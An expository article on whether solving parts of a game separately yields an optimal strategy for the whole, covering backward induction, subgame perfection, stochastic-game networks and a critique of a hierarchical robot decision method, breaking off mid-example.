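# Whether Equilibria of Sub-games Combine into an Optimal Strategy for the Whole Game

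## Games, equilibria and three ways to split a game

In game theory, a game is a model of a situation in which several decision-makers act and the result for each depends on what the others do. Chess, poker, auctions and negotiations are all games in this sense. Many games are too large for a computer to solve whole, so researchers cut them into smaller games, solve those separately and join the solutions. Here, a *sub-game* is any part that is solved separately. The joined strategy can be as good as one computed for the whole game at once, or much worse, even if every part was solved correctly. How good it is depends on where the game is cut, what the players can see, and what "optimal" means for the whole game.

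### A small game tree

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce most of the ideas. Two players each choose a hand at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The loser pays the winner 1, and a tie pays nothing. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) draws this game as a tree in which player 1 moves first and keeps the choice secret, then player 2 moves. Three branches lead from the start to the positions R, P and S, one for each hand player 1 can choose. Three more branches leave each of these positions, which makes nine endings.

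Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, describes the general form of such a tree. Every position before an ending belongs to one player, who picks one of the branches leading from it. Some positions may belong to chance, a fictitious player that picks branches with fixed, known probabilities. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game Farina uses as an example, chance moves first and deals each player a card. At every ending, each player receives a *payoff*, a number that measures how good the ending is for them.

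Player 2 has to choose without knowing whether the game has reached R, P or S. These three positions form an *information set*, a set of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Player 2 therefore makes a single decision that applies to all three. If every information set contains just one position, as in chess, the game has *perfect information*.

Suppose the players reveal their hands and play a second round, and the payoffs of the two rounds add up. Each of the nine endings becomes the root of another copy of the small tree, so the larger game has 81 endings. Each player has ten information sets, one in the first round and one after each of the nine results. This count assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that no player forgets their own moves or anything they have learned. In Farina's formal version, the paths to any two positions in the same information set must contain the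 same sequence of actions by the player who moves there.

A *pure strategy* specifies one hand at every information set, even at those that the player's own first move rules out. Each player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure strategies in the two-round game. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over pure strategies, which the player draws once before play begins. A *behaviour strategy* attaches a separate lottery to each information set. In this game it consists of ten lotteries over three hands, with twenty free numbers in total. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent under perfect recall, meaning that every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each position with the same probability. Behaviour strategies suit splitting because one can replace the lotteries inside a sub-game and leave the rest unchanged.

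### Equilibrium, value and exploitability

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. One round of rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players show each hand with probability 1/3. Every hand earns 0 on average against this strategy, so neither player can gain by changing.

The game is *zero-sum*, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, which is the *value* of the game for that player. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value on average, whatever the opponent does. *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that chess has a value too, provided that a threefold repetition ends the game in a draw. Either White can force a win,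 or Black can, or each can force at least a draw, but the proof does not show which.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, but other games can favour one player. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) calculated the value of a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. If both play perfectly, the dealer wins on average between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand from the other player.

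*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of the game's value when the opponent gives the best possible reply. If a player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to always show paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The opponent gains an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round, so the strategy's exploitability is 1/4. Always showing rock has an exploitability of 1, and the even mix has an exploitability of 0. When Burch and colleagues give one figure for a pair of strategies, it is the average of their exploitabilities.

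A highly exploitable strategy can still do as well as an equilibrium strategy in ordinary play. As Burch and colleagues note, a player who always shows rock earns 0 on average against an opponent who mixes evenly, the same as the even mix would earn. But if the opponent switches to paper, that player loses every round.

### Four meanings of "optimal for the whole"

Whether the solutions of the parts combine into an optimal strategy depends on what counts as optimal. In a two-player zero-sum game, the usual aim is a strategy with an exploitability of 0, which is a stricter standard than beating strong opponents. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. The program beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time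 world champion, by 15 games to one with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). That result puts it above the best human players but does not bound how much a perfect opponent could win against it.

The two standards can move in opposite directions, as they did for a poker program called Hyperborean. Its makers solved the 2009 version in fragments, which allowed a more detailed model of the game but gave no guarantee for the whole. Bowling and colleagues later tested the program against Cepheus, their own nearly perfect player. The 2009 version lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 22.5 for the 2008 version, but exploitability rose from 267 to 441. The improvement in match play is small, and the margins of error (2.6 and 2.7) overlap. The large rise in exploitability was calculated exactly, so it isn't due to luck.

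Many games are *general-sum*, meaning that the payoffs need not sum to zero. In these games, "optimal" often means only that the joined strategies form an equilibrium, and different equilibria can have different outcomes. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, one person proposes how to divide two apples with another, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets any. The game has equilibria in which the proposer gets both apples, one apple or none, and others in which the two fail to agree. If the strategies must also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that begins after a proposal, only the 2–0 and 1–1 divisions remain. A responder who is offered nothing gets nothing either way, so "accept" and "reject" are both correct solutions of that sub-game. The proposer's best proposal depends on which one the solver returns.

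For a team whose members share one payoff, the optimum is the best joint payoff, and an equilibrium may fall short of it. Suppose the one-round tree stays the same, but both players receive 1 if both show rock, 2 if both show paper, and 0 otherwise. Showing rock together is an equilibrium, since a player who changes alone lowers the payoff to 0, but it earns only half of what the team would get by showing paper together.

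A player may also know how one particular opponent behaves and want the best reply to that opponent. Against the player who shows rock half the time, always showing paper earns 1/4 a round, whereas the even mix earns 0. But always showing paper has an exploitability of 1, because it loses every round to an opponent who always shows scissors. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to exploit weak play instead of keeping to an equilibrium.

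Whether equilibria of sub-games combine into an optimal strategy for the whole game depends on what "optimal" means. A best reply to a fixed opponent can be built backwards from the end of the game, one information set at a time, even when the opponent holds hidden cards. An unexploitable strategy cannot, in general, be built from separate parts in this way, because the opponent can adapt to the combined strategy.

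### Splitting by stage, by level and by group

The safest way to split a game is to separate out a *proper subgame*, a part that starts at a single position known to all players, contains everything that can follow, and splits no information set. Two-round rock-paper-scissors has nine of them besides the game itself, one for each result of the first round. The part that starts at position R of the first round is not a proper subgame, because player 2 cannot tell R from P or S, which lie outside that part. Burch and colleagues observe that in games with hidden information, a part that starts at a single position generally has this defect. They instead work with larger parts, which a later section defines as public sub-games.

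Splitting a game by stage means solving the last round first and working backwards. In a game with two rounds, the payoff that players expect from the second round (the continuation value) is added to the payoffs of the first before the first is solved. In the two-round game here, the second round always has the value 0, so players can solve each round separately, and playing the even mix in both is an equilibrium of the whole game. If winning with rock in round one gave a player an advantage in round two, the first round's own payoffs would not be enough to solve it.

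Other splits divide a single decision into steps. A commander in a war game might decide to attack, then pick the unit to attack, then decide to use artillery, with no opponent moving between these steps. The choice of a hand can also be split, into an upper level with the options "rock" and "something else" and a lower level with "paper" and "scissors". If a separate solver handles each level and gives its two options equal weight, the result is rock half the time and the other hands a quarter each, which is the strategy from above with exploitability 1/4. Equal weights are right at the lower level, but at the upper level "something else" should get 2/3 because it stands for two hands.

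One can also split a game with more than two players by dividing the players into groups. Suppose three people each choose rock, paper or scissors once, play that choice against both of the others, and we solve the three pairings as separate games. Under the usual payoffs, the solution of every pairing is to choose each option with equal probability, so each player can follow both of their solutions at once. With other payoffs, the solution of one pairing might require a player to choose rock while the solution of another requires paper. The player can't follow both, because they make only one choice.

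### Why people split games

The main reason to split a game is its size. Burch and colleagues consider a game with S positions and cut it halfway to the end. The opening part, or *trunk*, and each of the sub-games then have on the order of √S positions, so a solver that needs only one part in memory at a time uses far less space. For checkers, with 5 × 10²⁰ positions, the square root is about 22 billion. The program also doesn't have to store the complete strategy, because it can work out the piece it needs when play gets there.

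Burch and colleagues compared two games to show how hidden information makes a game harder to solve. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues had solved checkers by decomposition in 2007. Two-player limit hold'em was still unsolved in 2013, although it is more than five hundred times smaller, with 9 × 10¹⁷ positions by the count of Burch and colleagues. The methods of the time had to store the whole strategy, which required hundreds of terabytes for this game.

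In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced a strategy for limit hold'em, a game with 3.16 × 10¹⁷ positions by their count. The strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, just under their target of 1. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years could not reliably tell such a strategy from a perfect one. They divided the game into 110,565 sub-games according to the bets and cards that both players see, and spread these over 199 machines, while another machine held the trunk. In each of 1,579 passes, the machines updated every sub-game and sent values back to the trunk. The split made the storage and computation manageable, but the sub-games were solved together rather than independently and then joined.

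Games with perfect information can still be solved by decomposition in the plainer sense. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents an 89.6-gigabyte table that covers the standard Connect Four board. A solution is *strong* if it gives the correct value of every position that can arise, and *weak* if it gives each player a strategy that secures the value from the start. Bowling and colleagues point out that a strong solution is not well defined when players have hidden information, because a position in the middle of such a game has no unique value. This is a serious obstacle to solving the middle of a game by itself.

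*Othello Is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a weak solution of Othello, a game with roughly 10²⁸ positions, and finds that perfect play leads to a draw. Takizawa listed 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares and selected 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. This small subset is enough because proving that a side can secure a result requires only one good move for that side at each turn, although it requires considering every move by the opponent. Takizawa then used a computer cluster to confirm the predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

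Go has been solved only on small boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) gives values for boards of up to 30 points under a rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier position of the whole board. Both players see everything, but the legal moves depend on the history of the game, so the same arrangement of stones can have different values depending on how it was reached. A program that reuses a stored result without checking the path may therefore be wrong. The rule also changes final results, with Black winning the 4×7 board by 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but by only 12 under this one. Kharma and Schintke found a quick test for whether a stored proof remains valid on a new path. It cut the search effort by a factor of about 6,000 compared with reusing proofs only when the board and the set of earlier boards were identical.

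## Splitting by stage when past moves are visible

When players can see every past move, equilibria of the later parts of a game combine with an equilibrium of the earlier part to form an equilibrium of the whole game, as long as the earlier part's payoffs include the value of the later parts. Harold Kuhn proved the basic result in 1953, and it extends to games in which play can return to an earlier stage.

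### Backward induction

*Backward induction* means solving a game from its last decisions to its first. *Kuhn's Theorem* (Nebel, Mattmüller and colleagues, 2013) demonstrates it on a small tree in which player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 sees the choice and replies.

| Player 1's move | Player 2's reply | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 | 5 |
| A | D | 2 | 3 |
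| B | E | 2 | 4 |
| B | F | 0 | 8 |

After A, player 2 gets 5 from C and 3 from D, so player 2 picks C. We can now replace that decision with the payoffs (1, 5). After B, player 2 prefers F, which pays 8 instead of 4, so we replace this decision with (0, 8). Player 1 now chooses between 1 from A and 0 from B, and picks A. Either move could have given player 1 a payoff of 2, but only through replies that player 2 has no reason to choose.

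The value of a position where chance moves is the average of the values that follow, weighted by their probabilities. In another example from Nebel and colleagues, move A leads to a coin toss between (0, 6) and (2, 2), so it is worth (1, 4). Move B leads to (0, 3) with probability 1/3 and (3, 3) with probability 2/3, so it is worth (2, 3). Player 1 chooses B because it gives an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1.

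The method visits every position, so it is slow on large trees. With b options at each decision and m moves in a row, the work grows as bᵐ.

### Kuhn's decomposition theorem

The pieces can be larger than single decisions. Suppose a game contains a proper subgame starting at a position X. We can shorten the game by replacing the subgame with a single ending at X that gives each player their payoff from one of the subgame's equilibria. Kuhn proved that any equilibrium of the shortened game, joined with that equilibrium of the subgame, is an equilibrium of the whole game. Players may have hidden information within either part, as long as the split does not divide an information set.

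To see why, suppose a player switches to another strategy for the whole game while everyone else keeps to their joined strategies. Replacing the part that applies after X with the player's equilibrium strategy for the subgame cannot lower the player's payoff, because the equilibrium strategy is a best reply there. The resulting strategy differs from the player's joined strategy only in the shortened game, where the player's equilibrium strategy is also a best reply. So the alternative cannot give the player a higher payoff than the joined strategy.

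Two-round rock-paper-scissors shows why the payoffs at X matter. Suppose a player who wins the first round with rock receives an extra 1 from the opponent in the second round, whatever happens there. The second round is then worth 1 to that player, and 0 to both players after any other first-round result. The even mix is still the equilibrium of every second round. But rock against scissors in the first round is now worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the first-round equilibrium becomes paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. A player who solves the first round on its own payoffs still mixes evenly, and an opponent can exploit this by always playing rock in that round. Rock then wins 2 a third of the time and loses 1 a third of the time, so the opponent gains 1/3 on average. The joined strategy therefore has an exploitability of 1/3, even though each round was solved correctly on its own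 payoffs.

The converse of Kuhn's theorem holds only in part. If the players' strategies form an equilibrium of the whole game, the parts before X form an equilibrium of the shortened game. The parts after X are guaranteed to form an equilibrium of the subgame only if play reaches X with positive probability. Otherwise, a player loses nothing by planning a bad move there.

### Plans for positions that play never reaches

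Osborne and Rubinstein give an example in which such a plan affects the outcome. A chain store has a branch in a city, and a competitor decides whether to enter the market there. The store earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and the store cooperates, and 0 if the competitor enters and the store fights. The competitor prefers entering to staying out if the store will cooperate, but prefers staying out to facing a fight. If the store plans to fight, the competitor's best reply is to stay out. The store then earns 5, the most it can get, so neither side gains by changing its plan alone, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if the competitor did enter, the store would do better to cooperate.

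In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement called *subgame perfect equilibrium*. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every proper subgame, including those that play never reaches. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten wrote that the definition was meant to rule out non-equilibrium behaviour in unreached subgames, but that it did not remove every difficulty there. In the chain-store game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one in which the competitor enters and the store cooperates. Backward induction always produces a subgame perfect equilibrium because it chooses a best move at every position.

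The concept suits models with several stages. Selten (2018) describes a model of competing firms that first decide whether to join negotiations over a cartel, then bargain over production quotas, and finally choose how much to produce. To solve it, one starts with the production stage under every possible agreement, then works back through the bargaining to the decision to join.

Subgame perfection is less convincing in long games. Suppose the store has branches in 20 cities and faces a different competitor in each, one after another. It will cooperate in the last city, whatever happened before. The competitor in the nineteenth city can therefore expect cooperation too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier city. Every competitor enters, and the store earns 40 in total, compared with 100 if all of them stayed out. Osborne and Rubinstein find this plausible for a few cities but not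 for many. A competitor who has watched the store fight again and again must still expect it to cooperate, because the store cannot build a reputation in this model.

The strategies joined by working backwards form an equilibrium of the whole game, but they can also leave every player worse off than necessary. In an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein, player 1 can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If player 1 continues, both players name a non-negative whole number at the same time, and each receives the product of the two. Whenever one player names a positive number, the other gains by raising their own, so the only equilibrium of this sub-game is for both to name 0. Player 1 therefore stops, although each player would have received 100 if player 1 had continued and both had named 10.

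### The one-deviation property

In a game of limited length with visible moves, a set of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player, at any position, can gain by changing only the move there. Game theorists call this the *one-deviation property*. It lets us check for subgame perfection by testing changes to one decision at a time, without comparing each player's strategy with every alternative in every proper subgame.

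To prove this, suppose a player can gain by changing several decisions. Among all the profitable changes, consider one that alters as few decisions as possible, and look at the last altered decision in the tree. If changing that decision alone did not help from that point on, the player could undo it and still gain with one fewer altered decision. This contradicts the choice of the smallest profitable change, so changing that decision alone must be profitable in the subgame that starts there.

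Nebel and colleagues apply the property to a game in which player 1 has three decisions and player 2 has two, each between two moves. Player 1 therefore has eight strategies and player 2 has four. Confirming that a given pair of strategies is subgame perfect requires only five comparisons, one for each decision.

The property can fail in a game without an end. In one example, a single player can stop or continue at every step. Stopping always gives a payoff of 0, and continuing forever gives 1. The plan to stop at every step passes the test, because continuing once and then stopping also gives 0, but this plan is worse than never stopping. If each step of delay shrinks payoffs by a fixed factor, this counterexample disappears, because a reward that comes only after infinitely many steps is worth nothing at the start.

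Kuhn also proved that every finite game with perfect information has a subgame perfect equilibrium. Finiteness matters here too, because a player who may name any number below 1 and receives that number has no best choice. A cake-splitting game from Nebel and colleagues can have the same problem. Player 1 proposes how to divide a cake among three people, and the other two accept or reject at the same moment. Unless both accept, nobody gets anything. After every proposal, "both reject" and "both accept" are each an equilibrium of the remaining sub-game. Suppose the two responders accept exactly those proposals that give player 1 less than half. Their responses are then an equilibrium in each of these sub-games, but player 1 has no best proposal, since a slightly larger share below one half is always available. These sub-game equilibria therefore do not belong to any equilibrium of the whole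 game.

When players move at the same time, the one-deviation property still holds, but an equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would always have gained by switching. With mixed strategies, every finite game has an equilibrium, so backward induction can continue through such stages.

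### Adding the value of what comes next

A game tree treats every history separately, even if many histories lead to the same situation. *Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) replaces the tree with a network of small games. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. In Zhu's version, some places hold games, and each game's outcome determines where the token goes and so which game comes next. Play can reach the same game by many routes, and can return to it.

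Consider one player in one of these sub-games. The payoff that counts for the whole game is

Q(a) = R(a) + γ Σ Ψ(q | a) V(q)

- a is a combination of actions, one for each player in the sub-game.
- R(a) is the player's immediate payoff from that combination.
- q stands for whatever may come next, either another sub-game or a final result. The sign Σ means that one adds up the terms for every q.
- Ψ(q | a) is the probability that q comes next if the players choose a.
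- V(q) is the continuation value, which is what the player expects from q onwards.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a payoff one stage later counts for nine tenths of an immediate one.

Each player has their own R, V and Q. A *myopic equilibrium* is an equilibrium of the sub-game with payoffs R, and an *augmented equilibrium* is an equilibrium of the same sub-game with payoffs Q.

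Zhu's central theorem is about *stationary* strategies, in which a player's lottery over actions depends only on the current sub-game, not on how play got there. Such strategies form an equilibrium of the whole game from every starting point exactly when they form an augmented equilibrium in each sub-game, with continuation values computed from those same strategies. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to a strategy that depends on the history.

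If a player could do better by changing their strategy in some augmented sub-game, they could also gain in the whole game by making that change on the first visit and then returning to their original strategy. To prove the converse, Zhu fixes the strategies of all players but one, who then faces a decision problem with no opponents. The best achievable values in this problem satisfy an equation with only one solution. If the player can't do better in any augmented sub-game, their current values satisfy this equation, so those values are already the best achievable.

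Zhu doesn't present this theorem as new. The theorem applies the one-deviation property to *stochastic games*, in which the players' choices influence which of several situations they face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953. Zhu also calls backward induction on the network classical. Zhu's claimed contributions include the rules that turn outcomes into tokens, the analysis of how links between games change incentives, and theorems on joining whole networks.

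### A maintenance job in two stages

Zhu applies the theorem to an invented example. A machine is vibrating unusually, and its operator and a maintenance contractor each choose high or low effort in preparing the repair. If both choose high effort, they move to a verification stage. Otherwise they move to a recovery stage, which is worse if both chose low effort.

In the verification stage, each party starts with 4, loses 3 if it delays and loses 1 if the other party delays. Neither delays, so the stage is worth 4 to each. In the recovery stage, the deductions for stalling are the same, but each party starts with −2 if one party chose low effort and −4 if both did. Neither stalls, so each keeps its starting amount. The table gives the operator's payoff first and uses a discount factor of 0.75.

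| Effort (operator, contractor) | Immediate payoffs | Value of the next stage to each | Augmented payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 2, 2 | 4 | 5, 5 |
| High, low | −1, 3 | −2 | −2.5, 1.5 |
| Low, high | 3, −1 | −2 | 1.5, −2.5 |
| Low, low | 0, 0 | −4 | −3, −3 |

With the immediate payoffs, each party does better by choosing low effort whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 against high effort and 0 instead of −1 against low effort, so the only myopic equilibrium is for both to choose low effort. With the augmented payoffs, each party does better by choosing high effort. It gets 5 instead of 1.5 against high effort and −2.5 instead of −3 against low effort, so the only augmented equilibrium is for both to choose high effort. Each party therefore gets −3 if the stages are solved separately and then joined, but 5 if the continuation values are added first.

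The discount factor determines how much the next stage affects the decision. Below 1/6, low effort remains the only equilibrium. Between 1/6 and 1/2, there is an equilibrium where both parties choose high effort, one where both choose low effort, and a mixed one. Above 1/2, high effort is the only equilibrium.

Which stage each outcome leads to can matter more than the size of the reward. In another version of the example, joint high effort leads to an authorisation stage and every other combination leads to the same recovery stage. If one party chooses low effort, the other cannot affect what comes next and saves 1 by choosing low effort too. Both choosing low effort is therefore an equilibrium however valuable authorisation is. A large enough reward only adds a second equilibrium, in which both choose high effort.

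### When each part's own payoffs are enough

One can leave out the continuation values if no player's action changes the probabilities of what comes next. The term γ Σ Ψ(q | a) V(q) is then the same whatever the players do, and adding the same amount to all of a player's options does not change which one is best. Zhu proves that if no action affects these probabilities in any sub-game, any collection of myopic equilibria is an equilibrium of the whole game.

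A series of unrelated matches played in a fixed order satisfies this condition. The condition would fail if the winner of one match chose the opponent for the next. It is sufficient but not necessary. Only differences between continuation values can change a player's best reply, so actions may also influence what comes next without affecting incentives if all the possible continuations have the same value. In ordinary two-round rock-paper-scissors, each first-round result leads to a different copy of the second round, but every copy is worth 0.

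### Loops

Backward induction needs a last stage to start from. If play can return to an earlier sub-game, the value of each sub-game in the loop depends on the others, so one cannot simply assume a value for any of them.

Suppose that in the maintenance example with the authorisation stage, recovery sends the parties back to the planning stage. Let authorisation be worth 5 to each party and the discount factor be 0.9. If both always choose high effort, planning is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 to each. If recovery costs nothing, it is worth 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, because the parties cooperate when they return to planning. A party that chooses low effort once then gets 3 + 0.9 × 5.85 ≈ 8.27, which is more than 6.5, so high effort is not an equilibrium. Setting the value of recovery to 0 would lead to the wrong conclusion that it is. If recovery costs each party 3, it is worth only 2.85. Choosing low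 effort once then yields about 5.57, so high effort becomes an equilibrium. Both parties always choosing low effort also remains an equilibrium. They then alternate between planning and recovery forever, and planning is worth −14.21 to each.

In zero-sum games, Shapley's method starts with any guess V for the values of the sub-games. It uses V to calculate the augmented payoffs in each sub-game, solves each sub-game separately with those payoffs, and takes the resulting values as the next guess. This step is called the *Shapley operator*. If two guesses differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one step. Repeating the step therefore converges to the same values from any starting guess, and these are the values of the whole game.

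Zhu illustrates this with an intrusion into a company's computer network. The attacker has reached the IT site and is trying to move to a server that holds valuable files. The attacker picks one of two techniques, and the defender guards against one of them. The move succeeds with probability 0.09 if the defender guarded against the chosen technique and 0.6 if not. Success gives the attacker a payoff of 10 and leads to the server, while failure gives a payoff of −2 and leaves the attacker at the IT site to try again. The discount factor is 0.85.

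The attacker can't return to an earlier stage from the server, so we can solve the server sub-game first. The defender decides whether to plant decoy files, and the attacker either takes files at once or spends time identifying the real ones first. Without decoys, the attacker gets 15 by taking files at once and 14 by identifying the real ones first. With decoys, the payoffs are 8 and 11. In equilibrium, the defender plants decoys and the attacker identifies the real files first, so the server is worth 11 to the attacker.

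At the IT site both sides mix their two options evenly, which gives each attempt a success probability of 0.345. If we start with a guess of 0 for the site's value and apply the Shapley operator repeatedly, we get 5.37, 8.35, 10.02 and 10.94, and the sequence approaches 12.11. The error of any guess is at most the size of the next change divided by 1 − γ, so we can bound it without knowing the true value. At 10.02 the next change is about 0.93, so the error is at most 6.2, and the true error is 2.1.

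The same order works for any network. A *strongly connected component* is a largest possible group of sub-games in which play can get from each one to every other. Once play leaves a component, it cannot return. One can therefore solve the components in reverse order, starting with those that lead to no others, so that the values of all later components are known at each step. A component with a single sub-game and no loop needs to be solved only once, while a component with a loop needs repeated use of the Shapley operator.

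In general-sum games, the components can still be solved in this order, which is ordinary backward induction when there are no loops. Within a loop, the repeated steps may not converge, and there may be several equilibria with different values. The choice among them affects every earlier stage, as a later section discusses.

### Why the costs add

The number of endings in a game tree multiplies with each stage, so eight rounds of rock-paper-scissors have 9⁸, or about 43 million, endings. But if each round has the same moves and payoffs whatever happened before it, it only has to be solved once, and solving eight small games with nine endings each is enough. Zhu shows that the computation needed to solve a zero-sum network is the sum of the computation needed for its sub-games, counting each sub-game in a loop once per repetition.

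An earlier study by Yang and Zhu modelled attacks on a company network with 39 segments. According to Zhu, the split model has about 10⁴ tree positions, whereas a single tree for an eight-stage attack would have roughly 10²⁵. These figures compare model sizes, not measured running times. The reduction depends on treating different histories alike once they lead to the same segment.

When a past event does matter, the model needs extra copies of the sub-games that event affects. Suppose the attacker may steal a login credential at the IT site, and the credential makes it free to identify the real files on the server. The server sub-game then needs two versions, worth 12 to an attacker with the credential and 11 to one without it. Zhu points out that only the sub-games between where such an item appears and where it is used need separate versions. If a network of 39 sub-games had one such item,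 relevant to only one of them, it would grow to 40 sub-games, whereas tracking the item everywhere would take 78.

Splitting also means that extending a model takes less work. Zhu adds a phishing attack that gives the attacker another way into the IT site. Solving the new sub-game requires only one number from the old model, the IT site's value of 12.11. The phishing stage then has a value of 5.90, the same as when Zhu solves all three sub-games from scratch. This works because nothing in the old network leads back to the phishing stage.

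### Replacing a sub-game with a rough summary

An analyst may not want to model every sub-game in detail. Zhu gives a bound on the error that a rough summary causes in a zero-sum network. For each summarised sub-game, let ε be the difference between the value that the summary gives and the value that the full sub-game gives, when both use the correct continuation values. The error in the value of any sub-game in the network is then at most

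max ε / (1 − γ)

where max ε is the largest such difference. The proof takes one step of the Shapley operator. If the largest error in the network is e, at most γe of it can come from errors in continuation values and at most max ε from the summaries. So e ≤ γe + max ε, and rearranging gives the bound.

In the intrusion example, a rough summary of the server might omit the decoys, so that the attacker takes the real files for 15. The correct value is 11, so ε is 4 and the bound is 4 / 0.15 ≈ 26.7. The actual error is 4 at the server and 2.65 at the IT site, where the value is 14.75 instead of 12.11. The bound is loose because it allows for the same error at every stage forever, but the attacker reaches the server only once.

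The bound applies to values, and an error in value need not lead to a worse strategy. At the IT site, the even mix is the equilibrium for both sides with or without decoys, so the mistaken value doesn't change how either side should play. In the maintenance example, a mistaken value can do harm, because a change in continuation values can reverse what both parties should do.

### What the players must know, and when

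Zhu's equilibrium results assume that only one sub-game is active at a time. If two intrusions run at once and the same few analysts must respond to both, the defender's options in one depend on the situation in the other. The two sub-games must then be solved together, covering every combination of their situations. Parallel games can be solved separately if they share no resources and each player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from both.

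The players must also enter each sub-game with the same information about it. They may hide moves from each other during a sub-game, as when the defender plants decoys that the attacker cannot see, but they must not carry private information into the next one. Zhu warns that if they do, equilibria computed separately for each sub-game are generally not enough, even if they allow for the players' uncertainty.

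Solving the two versions of the server separately assumes that the defender knows whether the attacker has the stolen credential. A defender who did not know would have to choose one plan for both versions. In Zhu's example this makes no difference, because planting decoys is the best choice in either case. If the best defence differed between the versions, the best plan would depend on how likely the attacker was to have the credential, and so on what both sides had done at the IT site. The server could then no longer be solved before the IT site.

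## Splitting one strategy into levels of decision

One can also solve the levels of a single decision, such as the war-game commander's, as separate small games. The solutions always combine into a complete plan, but whether that plan is good depends on what the payoffs at each level include.

### The Game-theoretic Utility Tree

Yang and Parasuraman (2023) proposed a method of this kind for teams of robots, the Game-theoretic Utility Tree, in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their main example is a simulated game in which a team of explorers looks for treasure while hostile aliens block the way. When the explorers meet aliens, they make three decisions in order, each of which is a zero-sum game with its own payoffs.

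| Decision | Explorers' options | Aliens' options | What the payoff measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | Attack or defend | Attack or defend | Probability of winning |
| Which opponent | The nearest, the weakest or the strongest | The same three | Energy |
| How | One, two or three groups | Act independently or follow each other | Health |

The result of one level determines the payoffs at the next. If the explorers decide to attack, then at the second level they compare the energy they would use against each possible target. The method also multiplies the probabilities across levels. If the explorers attack with probability 0.5 and, having decided to attack, choose the nearest alien with probability 0.4, they attack the nearest alien with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

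The method is appealing because its tables are small. The explorers have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 complete plans and the aliens have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, so a single table for the whole decision would have 216 entries. The three tables that the explorers use on any one occasion have 4 + 9 + 6 = 19 entries in total.

### The proof of optimality

The explorers' overall aim is to maximise their probability of winning minus the team's total costs. According to Theorem 1 of Yang and Parasuraman, explorers who solve the tree level by level have at least one "dominant strategy series", and it is optimal for this aim. The proof has four steps:

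1. The game at each level is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.
2. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a complete plan is the product of the probabilities at each level: P(X₁, X₂, …) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × …
3. Since every level has an equilibrium, none of these factors is zero, so the product is not zero either.
4. The explorers can therefore always find an optimal strategy.

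Every level has an equilibrium, and since each level is zero-sum, the explorers' equilibrium strategy secures the value of that level's own game. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the product, because the chain rule holds for any strategy, good or bad, and a non-zero probability only means that the explorers might carry out the plan. If they picked one of their 18 plans at random, even the worst would have a probability of 1/18.

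The theorem also conflates dominant strategies with equilibrium strategies. A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium but no dominant strategy, since rock is best against scissors and paper is best against rock. Proving that each level has an equilibrium therefore does not prove that any level has a dominant strategy.

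More seriously, the proof doesn't connect the payoffs at each level to the overall aim. The top level compares probabilities of winning and leaves out the energy and health that the explorers will lose. Yang and Parasuraman treat safety as a robot's most basic need, but in their tree health affects only the number of groups, which the explorers choose after deciding whether to attack.

In the model, the aliens' aim also changes from level to level. They try to reduce the explorers' chance of winning at the top level, the explorers' energy at the next and the explorers' health at the last. An opponent with a single aim would weigh all three together and might not play the equilibrium of the game at any level.

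### A counterexample with two levels

Suppose the explorers win with probability 0.6 if they attack and 0.5 if they defend, whatever the aliens do. The explorers then choose between forming one group or two, while the aliens choose whether to act independently or together. One group works better if the aliens act independently, and two groups work better if the aliens act together. After an attack, the explorers lose 0.1 with the right formation and 0.5 with the wrong one. After a defence, they lose nothing with the right formation and 0.2 with the wrong one.

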